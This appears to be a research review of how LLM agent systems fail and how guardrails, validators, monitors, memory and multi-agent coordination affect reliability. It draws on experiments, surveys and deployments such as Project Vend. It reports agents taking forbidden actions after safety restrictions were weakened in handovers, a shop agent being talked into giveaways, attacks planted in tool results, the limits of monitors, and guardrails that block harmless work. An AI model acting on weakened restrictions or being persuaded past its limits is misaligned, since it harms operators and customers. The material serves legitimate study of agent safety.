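In the study's best-known result on how errors spread, Kim and colleagues report that independent groups, which have no orchestrator, amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures can't mean that groups fail that many times as often as one agent, because a single agent failed on 53 percent of tasks and even a group that failed every time would fail less than twice as often.

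The 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text in the run records. The researchers applied one value per structure to all six benchmarks. They calculate the ordinary measure by dividing the group's failure rate by the single agent's, which gives ratios of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the first table imply ratios of 1.18 for independent groups and 1.01 for centralised ones.

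They also fitted a formula to predict success from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, a single agent's success on the task, and several measures of coordination. On combinations it had not been fitted to, the formula explained about 37 percent of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A much simpler formula using only capability and the number of tools and agents reached 0.360, so measuring coordination in detail added very little.

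The full formula is better at ranking structures than at predicting scores. It picked the best of the five structures for 87 percent of the combinations held back for testing, but these came from the same six benchmarks as the data used to fit it. The researchers acknowledge that it has difficulty predicting success rates on other benchmarks.

One practical rule from the study is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. The rule held in 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark on the two benchmarks with small samples. However, decentralised groups did slightly better than a single agent on workplace tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63 percent of the time. The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. Results from the same benchmark tend to be similar, and once Kim and colleagues accounted for this,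 the part of the formula behind the threshold was no longer statistically significant. The finding that tasks easier for a single agent are also easier for groups remained significant, but it is not evidence of a threshold.

### Fourteen ways for a group to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, started from failures instead of scores. They collected 1,642 run records from seven open-source frameworks for building groups of agents, covering programming, mathematics and general tasks. Their classification, called MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups:

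- System design covers ignoring the task's requirements, stepping outside an assigned role, repeating finished steps, losing the conversation history and not recognizing when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents covers restarting a conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and acting against one's own stated reasoning.
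- Verification covers stopping too early, checking too little and checking wrongly.

To build the list, six experts read about 150 records, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and noted what went wrong without starting from fixed categories. Three of them then independently labelled the same records, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

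OpenAI's o1 language model labelled the full collection. Its agreement with the experts was lower, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77 percent of the failures that the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported was not on their list, so the percentages for each type are approximate. Repeating finished steps accounted for 15.7 percent, not recognizing when to stop for 12.4 percent, and ignoring the task's requirements for 11.8 percent.

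A single agent can make all three of those mistakes. The collection contains no single-agent runs, so it can't show how many of the failures came from using several agents. But many of the failures concern the order of the work or when it ends, and a developer can change both without changing the model.

Cemri and colleagues tried this with ChatDev, a framework that simulates a software company with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. They had noticed that the chief product officer sometimes ended discussions before the chief executive agreed. In the first redesign, only the senior agent could end a conversation, and the reviewers had instructions to look for unusual cases. In the second, the agents revised their work until the chief technology officer confirmed that they had dealt with every review, or until they reached a fixed number of rounds.

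| ChatDev's success | Original | Clearer roles | Repeated review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 small programs, such as a chess game | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| HumanEval, a test of short functions | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

On the 32 small programs, these percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes. Changing who decides when the work ends seems to have helped, but only by three and five programs, and the better redesign still failed on 19.

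Their other test suggests that a new structure may be unnecessary. A pair of agents using GPT-4 solved 84.8 percent of 200 maths problems, and 89.8 percent after the researchers rewrote the prompt and asked for the answer to be verified. Replacing the pair with a solver, a programmer and a verifier raised the original score only to 85.5 percent, a gain that could be chance. With GPT-4o, each change raised the score to about 89 percent.

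### Information lost in a handover

Suppose a customer tells the airline's first agent to cancel only if the whole $240 goes back to her card. The agent's message to the payments agent reads "Customer wants to cancel, $240 due." The payments agent issues a $240 travel voucher. The voucher is consistent with the message, so a check that compares the two would pass.

If each handover has a 95 percent chance of preserving a condition, the condition has only an 81 percent chance of remaining after four. A handover can also weaken the condition, for example by changing "only if" to "preferably", and the next agent cannot detect that the original was stricter.

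Cemri and colleagues describe a failure in which one agent didn't pass on information it had. A supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone service with an email address. The second agent read in the documentation that the login required a phone number, but it neither told the supervisor nor asked for the number. It kept trying the wrong login, and the task failed. The two agents were communicating throughout, so more messages would have helped only if one of the agents had brought up the phone number.

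A group of agents can lose less information than a single agent. Kim and colleagues measured how often agents failed to use facts established earlier in the task. The rate was 16 to 25 percent for single agents, 24 percent for independent groups and 8 percent for centralised groups, where the orchestrator brought the facts together. Misread messages, conflicts over who does what and mismatched records occurred at a rate of 12.4 percent in hybrid groups, compared with 1.8 percent in centralised ones. Hybrid groups have two routes for every message, which may make it harder for agents to know which version is current.

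A model can drop a condition even without a handover. Chang and Geng asked Claude 3.7 to schedule a family's Thanksgiving dinner for 6 p.m., with airport pickups and a rule that someone must stay home while the turkey cooks. The first plan worked. When one traveller's arrival moved from 1 p.m. to 4 p.m., the new plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive, shortened the side dishes' cooking time and moved dinner to 6:30. All of these conditions were still in the conversation. OpenAI's o1 kept them but added an unrequested 30 minutes to a drive in case of traffic.

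Their remedy keeps each person's location, next move and conditions in a store outside the conversation. When plans change, the system returns to the last saved state and combines the old conditions with the new ones. Two checking agents with very short contexts review travel and cooking separately. The refund could be handled in a similar way, with code copying the booking number, amount, payment method and customer's exact words into fixed fields so that no agent has to summarize them. Shared memory can also hold those fields, but the payment tool should still check them before any money moves.

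### A supervisor that reads the logs

A separate layer can also coordinate the agents that do the work. Balakrishnan and colleagues gave six agents a large body of Python code and asked them to add type annotations, which state what kind of data each part of a program handles. In the basic version, the agents messaged each other to claim files. In the other version, an additional agent read the others' logs and sent out useful information.

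With the supervisor, the group finished 17 percent more files in the same time and used 41 percent fewer tokens. Without it, each agent had to discover the same fixes for setup problems, and some worked on files that others had already done. The researchers also asked the agents to share such information among themselves, but the agents typically stopped doing so as their contexts filled with task details. Agents seem to stop following an instruction to share information as they would any other instruction in a long context, whereas sharing information was the supervisor's only job.

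The result comes from one comparison on one task. The comparison counted files but did not measure whether the annotations were right. Adding annotations is also easy work to divide.

### When one agent is the better design

A routine refund should stay with one agent. Each step depends on the one before, and the whole case fits easily into one context, so dividing it would add handovers without letting any steps run in parallel. The Minecraft results are another reason for caution about dividing this kind of task, although refunds differ from a game in many ways.

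The claim for the ruined trip is a better candidate for a group of agents. The hotel's cancellation terms don't affect the car rental, an orchestrator can check each amount against a receipt, and five agents working at once could answer the family sooner. But the airline should first try a single agent with the same total budget and the same final check. If it compares five agents and a reviewer with one agent and no reviewer, it may credit the group for an improvement that came from the reviewer. The airline should also consider whether the group's results justify the tokens it uses. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as a centralised group.

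An airline may want two agents even if they succeed no more often than one. The first could read customers' messages but have no access to the payment tool, while the second makes payments from a fixed form and never sees the messages. A customer's false story could still affect what goes into the form, but it couldn't directly persuade the agent that pays.

These comparisons mostly measure average success, and a group of agents can raise the average while making individual results harder to predict. Zhuang and colleagues ran each of their 82 assignments three times. When GPT-5.4 started from scratch after every failure, all three runs ended the same way on 74 assignments. When it continued from where it was and a second model reviewed every action, all three runs ended the same way on only 40. The airline would need to run both designs several times on the same claims before choosing one.

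## How the five parts affect one another

A check that performs well when tested alone can still fail inside an agent, because the other parts supply its inputs. A grounding check depends on what the memory retrieves, and a reviewer depends on what the coordinating code sends it. Most experiments on agents change one part and keep the rest fixed, so they can't reveal this dependence.

### How a fault in one part gets past another

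Suppose a customer tells the airline's agent that storm cancellations allow refunds for 48 hours. The policy has no such rule, but the agent saves the claim as a note without recording that it came from a customer. A week later, a search for another customer's request returns the note, and the agent tells that customer she has 48 hours. A grounding check compares this answer with the text in the agent's context. The answer passes because that text includes the note, even though the note's only source is the first customer's claim.

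The system should catch such a claim before storing it. Han (2026) tested this in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, using puzzles in which several agents report clues to a shared record and a language model answers from it. One report had a valid format but misstated its clue. Checking reports against the original clues kept it out of the record, and accuracy was 50 percentage points higher than when software checked only the format (30 paired trials, 95 percent interval 30 to 70 points). The airline would likewise have to compare the note with the policy page before saving it.

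A validator can repeat the agent's error if both consult the same source. Suppose the airline shortens its refund window from 48 hours to 24, but the search index still holds the old page. The agent offers a refund after 30 hours, and a reviewer looks up the policy in the same index and approves it. Even a perfect reader of the old page would approve the refund, so a better reviewer would not help here, although one may help when two judges merely tend to miss the same errors.

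Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the general form of this problem in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. If two situations leave the same record but call for different verdicts, a monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict in both and will be wrong in one. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. The airline needs something from outside the index, such as the revision date in the system where staff edit the policy. A reviewer that reads only the index cannot be guaranteed correct, but it could still be right most of the time if the index is rarely out of date.

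Guardrails and coordination can also work against each other. Suppose the refund tool rejects a forbidden payment and returns only the word "error". The scaffold has a retry rule meant for dropped connections, so it keeps resending the rejected request until the run hits its cap. Both pieces of code work as intended. To prevent this, the tool should return an error code that distinguishes a temporary fault from a permanent refusal, and the scaffold should retry only after a temporary fault.

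Adding an agent creates a handover that the existing checks may not cover. Suppose the airline's first agent finds that a refund needs a fraud review, and a new agent passes the case on for payment with the summary "fraud review outstanding, to be completed afterwards". The payment tool checks the amount and the booking, which are both in order, and pays the refund before the review is done.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in 1,296 trials with invented office tasks. In every trial, a first agent correctly identified something that blocked an action, such as a missing approval. When the handover stated the restriction directly, the second agent never took the forbidden action. When the handover left the approval for the next agent to sort out, the second agent took the forbidden action 61 percent of the time. A summary with a fixed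 structure still weakened the restriction in 28 percent of cases, but no forbidden action followed.

They then took 64 handovers, most of them damaged, and compared two remedies:

| | Forbidden actions | Handovers with a weakened restriction |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 85.2% | 95.3% |
| Second agent told to check for authorization | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| Full restriction put back into the handover | 0.0% | 0.0% |

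Telling the second agent to check prevented nearly all the forbidden actions but left the summary unchanged. If the airline later saves that summary to memory, or an auditor reads it, the fraud review will still look optional. The 85 percent figure is not an estimate of how often deployed agents make this mistake, because the second agent's standard instructions told it to trust the handover and proceed despite mere caveats.

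### The simulated settlement

Researchers have to change either an agent's reasoning or the rules around it, and hold the other fixed, to find out which one causes a failure. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) did this in *Where Reliability Lives* with a simulated mining settlement called Copperhollow, where software agents draw water, dig ore and haul it. A separate layer of code, which the paper calls the institution, checks every action they attempt against the actual state of the world. It then either accepts the action into a permanent ledger or refuses it with a coded reason.

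The original agents follow fixed programs and contain no language model. Each keeps a private store of statements, which the paper calls beliefs. A false belief can influence what an agent attempts but can't change the ledger. In terms of the five parts, the institution supplies guardrails, validation and a shared record, and the beliefs are the agents' memory.

Marsden and colleagues preregistered most of the work. Before writing the code for each change, they recorded the design, the starting conditions, the outcomes to measure and the grounds for discarding a run. This makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. The exception is their best-known result, the repair of a provenance rule. They had already seen that repair work in one run, so they preregistered only the procedure for repeating it.

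### Changing the rules around the agents

In the first half of the experiment, saboteurs cut the supports of a mine face at night, and the face collapses days later. A tribunal, also written in ordinary code, then decides what caused the collapse. Tool marks are good evidence of sabotage, but the tribunal examines them closely only when the collapse was a surprise. If the face already had a warning on it, the tribunal uses weaker evidence instead, such as beliefs about who neglected the maintenance.

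The provenance rule stores with each warning the safety reading that it replaced. A warning that jumped from "sound" to "failing" overnight then counts as sudden, and the tribunal looks at the tool marks. Without the rule, every warning looks long-standing. The team ran the settlement from 11 starting conditions with and without the rule, which gave 107 verdicts on sabotaged faces each time:

| Verdicts | Correct | Unexplained | False accusation |
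|---|---|---|---|
| Without the provenance rule | 35 | 28 | 44 |
| With the provenance rule | 75 | 28 | 4 |

With the rule, the tribunal reached the right verdict in 40 cases where it had blamed an innocent inhabitant without it. The number of unexplained cases didn't change, so the tribunal did not avoid false accusations by declining to decide. All of the improvement came from six of the 11 runs. Four other runs had no false accusations to remove, and the last had the same four false accusations with and without the rule.

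The team then used ten of the starting conditions to test what happened when the provenance information arrived only some of the time. When it arrived at least 75 percent of the time, 4 of 102 verdicts were false accusations, and when it arrived half the time or less, 39 were. The jump comes from how the team drew its random numbers, so 50 percent is not a threshold to use in other systems.

The usual indicators did not reveal the fault. The tribunal reached as many verdicts as before and left as many cases unexplained. In three runs, results even improved on a check of whether verdicts had sufficient grounds. The fault was visible only inside the tribunal, where the number of warnings classed as sudden fell from 35 to 0. An airline that tracks how many refunds its agent decides and how many it passes to staff could miss a similar fault in the agent's memory. To catch it, the airline would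 also have to track how the memory itself is working, for example by measuring the share of retrieved notes that still carry a source.

This result contradicted the team's central prediction, which was that worsening evidence would make the system less decisive before it made it less accurate. Hiding the agents' beliefs from the tribunal contradicted the prediction again, because accuracy rose slightly. The predicted pattern appeared only when the team hid the beliefs and also made the tool marks harder to read:

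| Readable tool marks | With beliefs: correct / unexplained / false | Without beliefs: correct / unexplained / false |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70 / 28 / 4 | 75 / 27 / 0 |
| Half | 35 / 37 / 30 | 39 / 63 / 0 |
| None | 0 / 42 / 60 | 0 / 102 / 0 |

When there was no physical evidence, the tribunal without beliefs left every case unexplained, while the tribunal with beliefs blamed an innocent inhabitant in 60 cases. An airline's agent could make a similar mistake when a booking lookup fails, by answering from notes about similar customers instead of reporting that it has no answer.

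Whether memory helped depended on what it contained. The saboteurs worked unseen, so no stored belief could have named them, and the table is therefore not evidence against memory in general. In a later preregistered test, the team gave one inhabitant a true eyewitness memory of each crime whenever possible. The tribunal then correctly named 16 saboteurs in 107 verdicts, and it never used an eyewitness memory to name the wrong one.

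### Changing the reasoning under the same rules

The second half kept the institution fixed and changed the agents. The team had chosen five properties in advance:

- The settlement has one accepted history.
- The institution refuses every invalid action with a coded reason.
- An agent that loses its private memory can recover its duties from the ledger.
- The institution never accepts the same work twice.
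- The institution never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

The team removed parts of the agents' reasoning, killed agents mid-task, replaced them with a language model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) and fed them false testimony. All five properties held in every run. The language model made 2,581 claims to have completed a duty, and none was false, so the check meant to reject false claims remains untested. The tests of the other properties were harder. After a restart, for example, the language model had no memory except what the institution gave it, and no work was duplicated in any of the three runs.

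Without the filter that decides which observations an agent stores, the average number of beliefs grew from 817 to 44,021, and accepted actions fell from about 17 per run to 6. In quiet conditions, the language model completed 321 to 429 accepted actions per run, compared with 16 to 18 for the original agents. Timing explains part of that difference, because the original agents followed a rota while the language model responded to events.

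The two kinds of agent also reacted differently to refusal. When another party had reserved a resource, the original agents asked for it 42, 41 and 39 times in three runs, because none of their code used the refusals. The language model was refused once, once and three times before it stopped asking. The team had said beforehand that this comparison was the most likely to reflect badly on its own design. The team doesn't claim that the model stopped because it read the reason for the refusal.

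In a related test, some of the original agents received only a generic failure signal instead of a reason. They retried about as often as agents given a reason but completed more accepted actions (24 against 16), and the team could not trace why. An explanation is of little use to an agent that cannot act on it, so the airline's coded refusals would achieve nothing without a retry rule that uses them.

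False testimony wasted more effort than any other change. The team told every original agent about a batch of ore that did not exist. Agents set to trust the source made about 900 futile attempts per run to act on the claim, while agents set to distrust it made none. The institution refused all 5,455 attempts. Agents also acted on false guesses that they had generated themselves during simulated sleep. In each of three runs, one such guess led to more than 800 refusals. The team had predicted that the agents would handle these guesses more carefully.

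The rules kept the ledger correct but didn't save the agents any time. In the airline's case, a guardrail could block every improper refund while customers wait for an agent that keeps proposing them. Preventing this waste requires either keeping the false note out of the agent's memory or having the agent stop proposing a refund once it has been refused.

### What limits the settlement results

Copperhollow is one simulated world, and the second half used one language model, at one speed, with three runs per condition. The paper is a preprint, and nobody outside the team can rerun the experiment yet because the team has not released the software. AI systems did part of the experimental work and drafting under human direction.

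The researchers did not change the rules and the reasoning at the same time, so the two halves do not form a crossed design. The tribunal in the first half contained no language model, so the experiment can't show whether a capable model would have noticed the missing provenance and made up for it. The survival of the five properties is also less surprising than it sounds, because the team built the institution to enforce them. Marsden and colleagues reply that databases are designed to stay consistent too, and that people still need to test whether they do under load. That is fair, but the load in these tests came from agents that were confused, interrupted or misinformed, and no test gave a capable agent a reason to look for a way round the rules.

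### Experiments that combine several parts

Han ran a small crossed experiment. Simulated reporters sent records to a shared pool, and a language model answered 60 questions from it. He varied whether software audited a quarter of the records, and whether the model saw the accepted records as they came or in an organized form.

| Correct answers | Records as they came | Organized records |
|---|---|---|
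| No audit | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| A quarter of reports audited | 80.0% | 75.0% |

Auditing raised accuracy by 33 points when the model saw unorganized records. Organizing the records made no detectable difference, with or without the audit. The audit may have helped partly because the simulated reporters adapted to the risk of getting caught. In a separate pilot, two language models made no false reports in 2,400 decisions, so there was no false reporting for an audit to deter.

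*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines coordination, validation and a guardrail in an airline agent. The agent first writes a plan in a restricted programming language, and a theorem prover checks every path through the plan against a set of rules. For example, it rejects a plan that could cancel a booking without first confirming that the customer hasn't already flown. During the run, a monitor checks each tool call against the same rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look in the remaining steps of the plan for another way forward.

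The team added these pieces one after another on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-Bench. Success here means completing the task without breaking a rule:

| | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Plus a check of the plan | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Plus ready-made procedures | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
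| Plus a check of each tool call | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Checking the plan alone prevented few violations, because the agent could depart from a correct plan. Checking each tool call ended the violations, as any complete rule enforced in code would. Success also rose, which the team attributes to the plan showing the agent what to do after a block. That explanation is unconfirmed, because the team never tested this monitor without a plan. Three existing guardrails without plans reached at most 50 percent success with GPT-5.4-mini and 36 percent with Gemini, but they used different rules. The team also corrected some of its rules while auditing the results, and each task ran only once, so the scores don't measure consistency.

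Removing parts one at a time can at least show what each one does. In *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026), an agent doing simulated household tasks has one memory for its progress and another for which actions are feasible. It succeeded on about 95 percent of tasks with both memories, 90 percent without the progress memory and 86 percent without the feasibility memory. Removing the progress memory increased the steps per task from 15 to about 20, though few of those steps were invalid. Removing the feasibility memory raised the share of invalid actions to 26 percent, twice the rate without the progress memory.

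Such tests can also show that one part provides a benefit people expect from another. *AgentSys* (2026) protects an agent from hostile instructions planted in tool results. Keeping those results out of the main agent's context cut the attack success rate to about 2 percent, even with the validator and the text filter removed. When Wang and colleagues tested MemGuard with parts removed, success fell most without the software that merges and retires old entries, and second most without the check on new ones. Even entries that were sound when they were added can go out of date, so a memory needs maintenance as well as checks on new entries.

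Many experiments of this kind are too small to be conclusive. In *AgenticSTS* (2026), an agent won three of ten games without a set of stored skills and six of ten with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, a test would need about 40 games per condition to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether two parts help or hinder each other takes even more runs because it requires comparing four conditions.

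### Whether an added part is worth its cost

Every added part can fail, takes time and costs money, so an agent with fewer parts might be more predictable. The best support for this objection comes from Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, which tested all 32 combinations of five common additions: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-review. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, a smaller set of additions did as well as the full set or better:

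| Score (1 is perfect) | Smaller set | All five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.233 (tool use only) | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.441 (tool use and self-review) | 0.372 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.396 (tool use only) | 0.398 |

Only the first row comes from repeated runs. The gap in the second row could be due to chance, particularly since the best of 31 smaller sets will often beat the full set by luck. The additions also overlap only partly with the five parts of a scaffold, because each addition was a block of text in the prompt. A rule in the payment tool takes up no room in the context window, so it can't distract the model in the same way.

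Liu also found that the effect of one addition depends on the others. With the 8B model, adding structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered the average score to 0.215, and adding self-review instead lowered it to 0.193, but adding both gave 0.220. These differences are small, and some could be noise. Still, a developer who tests additions one at a time could reject two that work better together.

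Soteria shows how a heavier design can raise costs. With Claude Opus 4.6, it raised success on the airline tasks from 52 percent without a guardrail to 88 percent. It also raised the cost per task from $0.32 to $0.80, mostly because the agent writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. The extra 48 cents would pay for itself if it prevented one wrong $240 refund in every 500 requests, but it would be hard to justify for questions about cabin baggage. On a set of office and file-handling tasks, Soteria cost less than running without a guardrail, but Opus completed only 19 percent of them, compared with 30 percent when it could break the rules.

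A delay in one part can undo the work of another. If a person takes 20 minutes to approve a refund, the booking may change in the meantime. The version check therefore has to come after the review, and if the booking has changed, the case has to go back.

Checks don't have to follow every step, though. Li and colleagues calculate how far apart they can be. If each step is right with probability *p* when all earlier steps were right, and the chance of an error-free stretch between checks must be at least *τ*, the longest stretch is

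*L* = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down

With *p* at 98 percent and *τ* at 90 percent, the formula gives five steps. It suits long jobs made up mostly of lookups. A cancellation or a payment needs a check immediately before it, even if the previous check was recent.

An added part can also cause errors of its own. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the agent's mistakes but talks it out of the right answer in 1 percent of the cases it had handled correctly. If *e* is the agent's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *f* the share of correct cases it spoils, the reviewer reduces errors only when

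*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

With 200 requests a day and a 4 percent error rate, the reviewer prevents four errors a day and causes about two. If the airline then adopts a model with a 1 percent error rate, the same reviewer prevents one error a day and still causes about two. The airline should then remove the reviewer, even though it is no worse than before.

Whether a better model makes an added part unnecessary seems to depend on what the part does. In three of Han's puzzles, rules for organizing shared information helped DeepSeek V3.2 a great deal but added nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could do the same work from the raw text. Soteria, by contrast, helped the stronger model more, raising success on retail tasks by 44 points for Opus 4.6 and 15 points for GPT-5.4-mini. A stronger model may be better at using a plan or recovering from a refusal, though the experiment did not test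 that explanation.

An airline could measure how the five parts affect one another in its own agent by testing every combination of parts switched on or off. There are 32 combinations, so running each one five times on 50 tasks takes 8,000 runs. That would cost roughly $2,500 to $6,400 at the prices recorded for Opus 4.6 in Soteria's tests. It would be harder to build the parts so that each can be switched off separately, and to repeat the test when the model changes.

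## Does deliberate design reduce failures in real use?

An airline that tested every combination of the five parts on simulated customers would know which one works best on simulated customers. To conclude that deliberate design makes agents fail less in service, it needs four things to be true:

- Many failures of deployed agents arise where design can act.
- The five parts reduce failures of that kind in tests.
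- The reduction carries over to real use.
- Better models or easier tasks don't explain the reduction.

If an airline's agent fails less this year than last, it may be because the airline improved its guardrails, changed its model or stopped giving the agent difficult requests.

### Where deployed agents fail

At IBM, Mulian and colleagues attributed nearly 38 percent of production failures to parsing errors, which a format check can catch, but they did not report the total number of failures. Cemri and colleagues identified 14 failure types, which also point to faults in design, but their records came from open-source frameworks, not deployed agents.

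Records of failures in daily use are much rarer. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) published one in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*. It covers his own repository of text files, which holds his job applications, language study and deadlines. Three AI agent tools edited the repository every day for six weeks in September and October 2026. He recorded 118 failures, their fixes, and whether the same kind of failure came back.

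| Kind of failure | Number | Came back | Did not come back | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Fault in the agent software or the model provider's service | 14 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Everything else | 36 | 12 | 6 | 18 |

Stale documentation is a problem of memory and grounding, so design can address it. However, 35 of those 48 cases came to light on one day, when he ran two audits of the whole repository. Excluding that day, stale documentation accounts for 13 of 83 failures. Malformed output and crashes together account for only two of the 118, so IBM's figure for parsing doesn't apply to every system.

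Even when a design change can address a failure, the failure may return. Of the 47 cases with a known outcome, 39 recurred. That share is probably too high, because a single repeat counted as a recurrence, while a fix had to hold for at least seven days to count as a success. The documentation checks stopped the exact patterns they targeted, but the documentation went stale in a different way within one to nine days of each new check.

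*AURA* (2026) describes agents that diagnose problems in a commercial recommendation system. In early runs, the model overstated how severe problems were because it was guessing the number of user sessions. The developers added code that catches this error. Design can address this kind of fault, but the paper reports no failure rate before or after the change.

Earlier sections described many tests in which these components reduced errors while the model and tasks stayed the same, although some also blocked useful work. In *AgentGuard* (2026), guardrails learned from past failures cut a coding agent's abnormal runs from 69.0 to 26.7 percent, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 49.0 to 42.0 percent.

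*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) covers tools that return wrong data without an error message. After finishing their method, the developers wrote six new kinds of fault to test it. On these faults, the method reduced wrong answers from 61.1 to 24.5 percent of runs, but it also reduced correct answers from 38.9 to 19.0 percent. Of the answers the agent gave, 44 percent were right, compared with 39 percent before, so most of the improvement came from answering less often. Real use also produces faults that the designers of the checks did not anticipate, so gains there may be similarly modest.

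### What teams with deployed agents do

The broadest evidence on real use comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses from people who build agents. They based their main analysis on the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot, which they call deployed agents. Not everyone answered every question, so the percentages have different bases:

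| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| The team sets the sequence of tasks in advance | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
| The agent runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 responses |
| People check the agent's outputs | 74% | 31 responses |
| A language model judges the outputs | 52% | 31 responses |
| Rules check the outputs | 42% | 31 responses |
| The team has no formal set of test tasks | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

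The three checking methods overlap, and all the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also had people review outputs. One insurance-approval system always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then searches for risks. Its agent decides how to do each step but can't change the order. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment where its changes had to pass tests.

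The interviewed teams also limited the damage an agent could do. One agent investigates software incidents and writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Another has the same access rights as the employee using it. Just over half of the deployed agents in the survey serve a company's own staff, who can often spot a mistake before it reaches a customer.

The teams credit these choices for their agents' reliability, and Pan and colleagues conclude that practitioners achieve reliability through system design. The study documents what the teams do and their stated reasons, but without failure rates or a comparison group, it can't establish how many failures the choices prevented.

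The study covers systems that had reached users, so it includes few abandoned projects. If 80 percent of abandoned projects also used fixed workflows, a fixed workflow would not distinguish the projects that survived from those that failed. A team may also restrict an agent because it is unreliable, so the most tightly restricted agents could have the most failures.

Reliability was still a problem for many of these teams. Of 29 respondents who ranked their challenges, 38 percent put core technical performance first, a category that covers speed and the ability to serve more users as well as reliability. The models have also changed since 2025, and some teams may now let their agents run for more than ten steps.

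### Project Vend before and after

Comparing one deployed system before and after a redesign can come closer to measuring an effect. In 2025 Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent based on Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, according to the programmer Simon Willison, staff talked the agent into handing out discount codes and free items, and its steepest loss came from buying metal cubes that it then sold below cost.

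Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the agent could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. New instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request. A second agent acted as chief executive and set sales targets, and a third designed and sold clothing.

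Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the compulsory research procedure one of the most effective changes, which is plausible because an agent that checks the cost first is less likely to sell at a loss. But the model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and the staff who were its customers grew tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic kept adjusting the system throughout, so the periods before and after the changes can't be clearly separated.

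The chief executive agent shows how one measure can mislead. After its introduction, discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunds and store credits cost the shop all the revenue from a sale, while a discount costs only part of it. The agent rejected over a hundred requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic suspects the shop became profitable in spite of it.

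Anthropic ran the shop, built the model and measured the results, and it published no overall failure rate. The project is a useful, detailed account of what can go wrong, but it can't separate the effect of the procedures from that of the newer models.

### Randomised tests on live customers

A company can avoid many of these problems by running two versions at the same time and assigning customers to them at random. Then a change in season or in customers' habits affects both groups equally. The technology company T-Tech has published such tests of two customer support systems, which it built and measured itself.

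*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses the same screens as a human operator. A second model, the critic, scores each important action, such as sending a message. The software carries out the action if the score is high enough and otherwise passes control to an operator. The critic learned from operators' decisions to accept or reject earlier suggestions. These decisions were imperfect training data, because 37 percent of rejections reflected an operator's preference or an optional step.

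One of their tests changed only who could end a session. In one group, an operator had to confirm the end of every session, while in the other, the system could end it alone if the critic approved. The test lasted a week, with about 17,000 customers in each group. Operators spent 150 seconds per customer when confirmation wasn't compulsory, 20 percent less than the 188 seconds they spent when it was. Other operators scored how correctly the cases were resolved, without knowing which version had handled them, and the scores showed no statistically significant difference.

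This is the kind of evidence needed to test the argument, because it comes from changing one check in a live system. The check apparently prevented few errors that the critic didn't already stop. But the test could have missed a small difference, and an average score can hide a few serious mistakes. Borovkov and colleagues also limited automation to low-risk actions, so the result doesn't justify removing human approval from large refunds.

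The other system answers questions about T-Tech's referral programme. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) compared it with the company's older scripted bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. Experts found at least one error in 9.3 percent of the new agent's reviewed interactions and in 25.9 percent of the bot's. With the agent, 80.8 percent of conversations closed without a human operator, compared with 63.3 percent with the bot, and fewer customers came back within 48 hours.

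That is a large fall in errors with real customers, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the two systems differ in almost everything. The new one has a language model, seven tools for looking up records and policies, a revised knowledge base and a step in which the agent checks its draft, so the test can't establish which part was responsible.

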